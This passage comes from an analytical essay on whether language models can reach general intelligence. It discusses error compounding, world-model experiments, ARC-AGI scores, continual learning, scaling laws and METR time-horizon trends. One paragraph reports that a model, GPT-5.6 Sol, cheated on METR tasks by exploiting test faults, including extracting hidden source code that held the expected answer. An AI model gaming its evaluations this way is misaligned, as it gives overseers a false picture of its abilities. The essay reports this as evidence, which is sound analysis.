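If e is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 steps is correct 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. If e falls to 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 steps is correct 37 per cent of the time, but an answer of 10,000 steps almost never is. LeCun accepts that training can lower e, but argues that it can't bring e to zero and that every autoregressive model must therefore fail at some length.

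Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way to correct them. Miranda's alternative allows for recovery. If a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 at each step, then its chance of being on course levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91 per cent, as the answer gets longer. That figure is relevant to a computer program that only has to pass its tests at the end, but it greatly overstates the reliability of an agent that might delete a customer's records halfway through. Miranda proposes comparing the two formulas with real success rates but reports no result.

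Also, only some tokens can derail an answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If one token in ten can derail an answer, the chance of success still decays as the answer gets longer, but more slowly. At e = 1 per cent, a 1,000-token answer contains 100 such risks and succeeds 37 per cent of the time.

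The best experiment on how errors accumulate is in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025). They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning and no outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model tested without a chain of thought, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns.

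To find out why the error rate rose as the task went on, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the model made. A long but correct history barely reduced the accuracy of models with over 200 billion parameters, but mistakes in the history still lowered it. Errors were therefore not independent, and the real pattern was worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

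Reasoning models did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue patterns in the text. They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while staying at least 80 per cent accurate. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without writing out its working. GPT-5, using a chain of thought, reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. A model with a 1 per cent error rate would have dropped below 80 per cent accuracy after 22 steps.

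The same formula can be used to argue for scaling. The chance of success falls to 50 per cent after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 for 0.1 per cent. Improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks small on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues caution that adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where the right next step is often unclear.

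Engineers can also reduce errors without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate request for every move and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote selects the right move with probability

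p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of four votes gives an error rate of about one in 100 million per move and a 99 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle. The real system used fairly small models and made no errors. But people had told it what counted as a step and how to choose the next one. In most long projects, the hard part is deciding what the steps are, and voting doesn't help if the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

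It is less clear how well agents recover from mistakes in realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He found that assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-hour task would have a 25 per cent chance at two hours and 0.4 per cent at eight. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

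Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted Gus Hamilton's finding that a different formula fits better, one in which the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The success rate at length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and a k below 1 means a falling failure rate. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If both had a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, the agent would complete 9 per cent of eight-hour tasks and the person 22 per cent. Agents were therefore more likely to complete long tasks than Ord had thought, though people still had an advantage.

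Even that conclusion is in doubt, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't show whether failure becomes less likely during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are very hard, and the agent's failure rate is constant for each kind. Its success on the hard tasks drops quickly as tasks get longer, while its success on the easy ones barely changes. The combined curve falls steeply and then flattens, exactly as it would if the agent became more reliable later in a task.

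Running the same task several times can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as once at a four-hour task. The task length at which agents have an even chance of four straight successes should then be a quarter of the length at which they have an even chance of one. Zhao cites measurements in which the length was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. The result could also mean that human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine.

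Compounding errors therefore count against a model that answers immediately. They also count somewhat against reading A in general, because today's agents still have many chances to fail during a long research project. They count only weakly against reading B, because a training method that developers already use fixed the tendency to repeat mistakes, which a larger model had not. They count against reading C mainly in work where no person or program can check the steps as they happen.

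### No model of the world

LeCun defines a world model in a way that engineers could test. The model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action the system might take. A person who imagines pushing a glass off a table is using one. LeCun thinks text contains too little information for a system to build such a model by predicting words.

His best-known support for this is a calculation he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A training text of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second. Roughly 10¹⁵ bytes have therefore reached the child's visual cortex, about 50 times as many as the text contains.

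The comparison is fragile. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* mentions a lower estimate for the optic nerve, about 2 million bytes per second, which would cut the ratio to about six. The Decoder reports that LeCun, in a later debate, put the child's total at 10¹⁴ bytes and called it similar to the training data of the largest language models, although 20 million bytes per second would still give about 10¹⁵. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of useful information, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data but learn to reason as well as anyone else. They do have touch and movement, so their case doesn't refute LeCun's more modest claim that intelligence needs experience of some environment, which he says could be simulated.

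*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, makes a more philosophical version of the argument. In its thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what words mean.

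Today's models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet contains plenty of such advice, while the octopus had only two people's messages. That is a fair reply, but it changes their claim from one about what form can never teach to one about how much text a system needs to give useful answers. If "meaning" by definition requires contact with things outside language, their conclusion holds whatever a text-only system can do, so we can't use it to predict how well such a system will perform. Bender and Koller also limit their argument to models trained only on text, so it doesn't apply to models that also learn from pictures.

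Researchers have used the board game Othello, whose whole "world" is 64 squares, to test whether predicting sequences can produce a world model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The network has 25 million parameters, and over 99 per cent of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

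Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the numbers inside the transformer. The probe was highly accurate. This showed only that the information was present, so they also changed the internal numbers to represent a different position. The transformer's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the internal board causes the predictions.

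Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network's internal code was simpler than Li's group had thought. The network represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, and the researchers could change its representation of a square by simple addition. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and had learned similar features of it.

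In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a model uses the correct theory of its world when it meets a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very well. Then they gave it a few examples of the forces acting on planets and tested whether it could predict the forces in other cases. A network that had discovered Newton's laws should be able to, since the force follows from the masses and the distances. This transformer could not, and it behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for particular cases.

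Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello, where models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. A network trained to name legal moves needs only the information about the board that determines those moves. This fits with the earlier results, because a probe can find the board inside a network even if the network would not rely on the whole board in a new task. The difference matters in practice because the models that did better on this test also learned related tasks better.

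Sequence prediction can therefore produce a real internal model, but that model may be shallow and fail outside its original purpose. Both sets of experiments used narrow training data, so neither is direct evidence about a system trained on most of the world's text. But they refute the view that predicting sequences can never yield more than surface statistics, and they show why fluent predictions are weak evidence of understanding.

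The premise that the model has only text doesn't hold for models that also take in images and video. LeCun expected this reply, and in 2024 he called the visual extensions of language models "hacks" and objected that developers had not trained them on video. His deeper objection is that predicting video works badly. A model can give a probability to each of 100,000 possible next tokens, but it can't list every possible next frame. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the pattern of a carpet that is not yet in view, and a system trained to predict every detail wastes capacity on trying. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns each image into a short summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next image.

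This is a good reason to think that JEPA might learn physics more efficiently, but a weaker reason to think that transformers can't learn it. Transformers can also process compressed summaries of images, and a system doesn't need to predict a carpet exactly to predict that a falling glass will land on it. GPT-5's low score for vision on the ten-ability definition shows that the gap was real in 2025, but GPT-4 had scored zero. The argument is strong against a model trained on text alone, but laboratories no longer build their models that way. It justifies lowering the probability for reading B somewhat if the definition includes physical skills, and slightly if it doesn't. It barely changes the probability for reading C, because engineers could attach a JEPA to a language model.

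### Failure on new problems

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on others. In work published in 1998, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. The networks then failed to copy odd numbers. A person sees the rule "repeat what you are given", but the part of the network that produced the last digit had learned only to output 0. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks, a combination called neuro-symbolic AI.

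François Chollet raises a related concern about exam results. When a model is trained on most of the internet, its training data includes something similar to almost any exam question, so a high mark may reflect memory rather than the efficient learning he calls intelligence.

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many critics took as confirmation of their view. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that could gradually be made harder. On one of these, the Towers of Hanoi, the models nearly always succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added. As the models neared the point where they began failing, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, even though the puzzles were getting harder. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

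Some replies criticized the design of the tests. Alex Lawsen noted that some versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, so the models lost marks for failing to solve them. He also argued that writing out every move for the larger towers could exceed the limit on answer length.

Another reply is that models fail at long puzzles because they make slips. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, from 31 for five disks to 1,023 for ten. A model that understood the method but got 1 per cent of its moves wrong would solve five disks 73 per cent of the time, seven disks 28 per cent, eight disks 8 per cent and ten disks almost never. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

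*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. The researchers gave each model the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi and labelled the disks at random so the model couldn't copy a solution from memory. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues reached a similar view, noting that the models in Apple's tests followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong.

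Even if this reply is right about the models' reasoning, they are still unreliable, which is a serious fault. It also doesn't explain why they wrote less as the puzzles got harder. But an unreliable system that knows the method can improve by checking its work, as the 20-disk solution showed, while a system that doesn't know the method can't. Apple's results are therefore much weaker evidence against readings B and C than they first appeared.

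Chollet's own ARC-AGI tests give better evidence of whether models can solve new problems, because he designed them to defeat memorisation. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Early language models scored close to zero. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with much more computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, and the reasoning models of the time scored only a few per cent on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

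ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, learn how the game works and carry out a plan. People solved all 135 games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the system needed, with the result squared and capped at 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent, so a low score can come from using many actions as well as from failing.

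The table gives scores under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which tests every company's model the same way. Some figures in the middle rows come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model, in order of score | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best score first reported at launch) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable models | about 20% |
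| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent under a different harness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents this as saturating the test. Both scores come from the same model weights. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses differ in what the model still has available when it makes its next move.

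Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down, and the rest of its reasoning is lost after each request. A person would face a similar handicap if, after each move in a game, they forgot everything except what they had written on a card. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which shortens long conversations so that they still fit into the prompt.

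Developers can set how much Astra reasons before it acts, and its scores at different settings support this explanation. Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the setting. Under the Provider Adapter, it ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and was 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none". Keeping earlier work therefore mattered more than extra reasoning at each move. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 under the Standard harness. In games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

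OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's overall score as 38.3 per cent with the new settings, against 7.8 per cent in the official test. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title reports a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

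Which figure to use depends on the question. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. The comparable figures are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them, but not software written for this particular test. He has good reason to exclude such software, because Claude Opus 4.6, with a harness built by hand for one game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The adapter used for Astra's 99.9 per cent contains no knowledge of the games, so that score is a fair measure of the model together with a general memory system. It is evidence for reading C, and to a lesser extent for reading A, because nobody changed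 the weights.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and what each planned action would change. These notes are a world model in LeCun's sense, although the games' worlds are tiny and their rules never vary.

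Sceptics can still question how new the games were. The format had been public since March, and developers could have trained later models on similar games. The Decoder describes a test of Opus 5 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about level with two rivals, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same type. We found no comparable result for Astra.

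ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of life has neither. That is the right conclusion, but the results are still some evidence that language models can do more than recombine familiar patterns. If they could not, a rise from below 1 per cent to above 60 per cent in six months would have been surprising, though less so if developers had trained them on similar games. A likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of reading B, and slightly more for reading C, seems reasonable. A ratio of 10 would require similar gains on private tests such as Witness.

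Chollet and Marcus's argument remains strong for the demanding definition of AGI, which requires original research. A scientist has to decide which questions are worth asking, and no ARC test measures that. For the lenient definition, the argument has lost most of its force since 2024.

### No learning after training

A language model with frozen weights doesn't make fewer mistakes after a few weeks of work, as a new employee does. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner, considers this a basic flaw. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, not what their own actions will cause. In his view, a system without a goal has no way to tell that one outcome is better than another, so it can't learn from its experience.

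Developers partly answer Sutton's objection by training models with reinforcement learning. When a model writes a program, failing the tests is a real consequence, and passing them is a goal in Sutton's sense. But this learning stops before customers use the model. Sutton expects systems that never stop learning to eventually overtake those that start from human text.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made the point about memory in October 2025, also to Patel. He compared the knowledge in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago, and the text in the prompt to working memory. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so at 16 bits per parameter, its weights have room for less than 0.1 bits per training token. While it runs, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, some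 35 million times as much.

This explains why a model can be precise about a document in its prompt but remembers most of its training text only vaguely. Karpathy thinks models lack a process that people have, perhaps during sleep, for turning the day's experiences into lasting knowledge. Notes and compaction preserve some of what happened, but they don't make the model better at the work the way practice does for a person.

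Ilya Sutskever's objection concerns how much data models need. In November 2025 he described two students to Patel. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that today's models resemble the first student, which would explain why they do well in tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. His example was a model that fixes one bug, creates another, and brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

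A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen roughly 100,000 times as much text. Defenders of language models often reply that children inherit part of their learning through evolution. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But it explains mathematics and programming poorly, because these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn them from few examples, which suggests to him that human learning rests on some better principle.

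Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, which is a partial counterexample. So a model that learns slowly in training can still learn quickly from its prompt. Slow training may not matter much if it happens only once and every later task benefits. There is also some evidence that neural networks don't always need huge amounts of data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only 7 million parameters and no pre-training achieved competitive scores on the grid puzzles. But these networks are not language models, and the puzzles cover a narrow range of skills.

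The obvious remedy for frozen weights is to keep training the model on its new experiences, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many different things, so changing them to add one fact can damage others. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training data with the new, though doing this every day for millions of users would be expensive.

Several groups are working on this. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model rewrite each new passage as study notes and then train on those notes. It then answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. As the model trained on more passages in sequence, its accuracy on earlier ones began to fall. In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a design called Hope, in which some parts of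 the network change quickly and others slowly, so that new information need not overwrite old knowledge. They tested it only on small models.

Of the four faults, this one weakens reading A the most under the middle definition of AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept text in the prompt as long-term memory. It is also a serious problem for reading B, because GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories, even though developers had used far more computation by then. More scaling is therefore unlikely to fix the fault, which should considerably lower the probability of B under the middle and demanding definitions. The fault matters little under the lenient definition, which doesn't require lasting memory.

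Under Reading C, engineers can add what is missing. The MIT experiment shows that a language model can absorb new facts into its weights, but so far only at a small scale and with some loss of old ones. Nobody knows whether a large model could keep learning this way for years. Sutton's and Karpathy's arguments give good reasons to expect the work to be hard, and perhaps slow, but no reason to think it impossible for a system with a language model at its core.

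## Reading the evidence on scaling

Supporters of reading B, the scaled-up model, expect more computation and data to supply what today's models lack. They rely on scaling laws, which relate the size of a model and its training data to how well it predicts text, and on trend lines, which follow test scores from one generation of models to the next. Both have been fairly regular so far. How much they raise the probability of AGI depends on what they measure and on whether developers can keep paying for more computation and data.

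### What a scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For each one they recorded the loss, which is the average penalty per token in next-token prediction, and they fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and a limited number of training tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

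In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that these constants fitted them badly. Rounding had distorted the exponents, and the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

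Hoffmann's team used their results to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows what the formula predicts if both numbers grow tenfold. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so increasing both tenfold requires a hundred times as much computation.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the parameters and data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
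| Loss, original constants (unrounded) | 1.921 | 1.806 | −6.0% |
| Loss, corrected constants | 1.974 | 1.886 | −4.4% |
| Part of the corrected loss above E | 0.157 | 0.069 | −56% |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.9 per cent (e to the power of −1.974). After the hundredfold increase, this rises to 15.2 per cent, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2 per cent. From these figures, sceptics can point out that a hundred times the computation reduces the loss by 4.4 per cent, while supporters can reply that it removes more than half of the removable loss.

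The advice to increase parameters and data at the same rate has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of data to parameters barely changes as the compute budget grows. The predicted losses are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits the original data well but predicts worse the further it is extended beyond them. Laws fitted to small models are also easy to get wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

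### From lower loss to greater ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one decisive token. If a larger model raises the probability of that token from 0.01 to 0.9, it will usually solve a problem that the smaller model nearly always failed, yet the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Getting slightly better at predicting punctuation could reduce the loss by the same amount.

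Chinchilla shows that a small drop in loss can matter a lot. It used about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times the data. By the corrected formula, its loss should have been only 1.3 per cent lower. Yet it scored 67.5 per cent on a broad exam called MMLU, more than 7 per cent better than Gopher, and also beat Gopher on a large range of other tests.

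Lower loss therefore usually comes with greater ability, but it is hard to predict which abilities will improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend. The 2026 work on small models cites a more encouraging result, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities.

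No point on the loss curve marks human-level intelligence, so the curve can't show whether scaling will reach AGI. Marcus (2025), *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, offers as one piece of evidence against "pure scaling" that xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times the computation of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. But starting from Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula predicts that 15 times the computation will reduce the loss by about 3 per cent, so a modest improvement doesn't refute the scaling law. Marcus is more convincing when he says that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that might not hold for ever.

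### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In late 2024, several investors and executives said gains from larger models were slowing. Since then, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and letting models use more computation on each answer.

Neither appears in Hoffmann's formula, which covers only pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after this stage can change test performance substantially, so models pre-trained with about the same amount of computation can perform very differently. A developer can therefore get a much better model without any change in the pre-training curve.

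A model can spend more computation on an answer by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making several attempts and choosing the best. Developers pay for training once, but this extra computation costs money every time a customer asks a question. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Even at the paper's more cautious rate, a factor of 4 a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in five years.

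Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is difficult to check, because success is hard to define and slow to appear. Marcus made a similar objection in early 2025, when developers were demonstrating reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code.

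Whether these gains count as scaling depends on the date of the claim. In 2022, reinforcement learning on checkable problems would have been a significant change to how developers trained language models. By 2026 it was standard, so using more of it falls under reading B. A sceptic who said in 2022 that more text and more parameters would not be enough may well have been right, but that doesn't justify the same confidence about reading B today. Likewise, if somebody invents a new kind of training in 2029 and it leads to AGI, supporters can't claim that the methods of 2026 would have done so.

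### What the test trends measure

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, gave models the same tasks, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate fell as the human time increased. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes, because the horizon measures human time.

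METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. By May METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50 per cent lies beyond the data, and a small change in assumptions moves that point a long way.

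When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people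 at rating philosophical arguments. The times for the longest new tasks are partly estimates, which adds some uncertainty to the new version.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks and can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It puts GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would be 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or about one every four months, which is close to METR's own trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely mostly on tasks with answers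 that are easy to check. No ECI score marks AGI, and a ten-point increase may not represent the same gain in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how quickly such tests become too easy for AI. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen from about 5 per cent, when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, to 97.6 per cent, reached by Astra, which then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set to 43, but no plausible correction would account for a rise of that size. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and this one did so in 14 months.

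These results are impressive, but people often extend such curves to AGI without saying what the curves measure. Suppose the best systems can now complete 40-hour tasks, the top of an estimate that Naam quotes. If horizons double every four months, they will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 5.6 doublings, or 23 months. This calculation concerns mostly software tasks with a clear test of success. Concluding that AI will then be able to do anything an employee does in a year also requires that the ability carry over to work without such a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds that many posts sharing the chart imply this conclusion. Someone who gives the continued trend a probability of 0.6, and the carry-over a probability of 0.3 if the trend continues, should give both together only 0.18.

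### Evidence from real work

Companies have begun to publish data on how well benchmark results carry over to real work. Naam compares the benchmark trends with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long.

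Part of this gap arises because METR bases its human times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves gaps of about a factor of 4 and a factor of 3. At one doubling every four months, systems would close both in roughly eight months.

Naam's evidence about the rate of improvement is therefore more important. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than expected from the benchmark trend, so the gap was widening. If that continues, the benchmarks will become a steadily worse guide to useful work. But this is only four months of data from one company, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves. An improving system could then show a flat success rate, just as an improving surgeon who takes on more difficult patients may not have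 a better survival rate.

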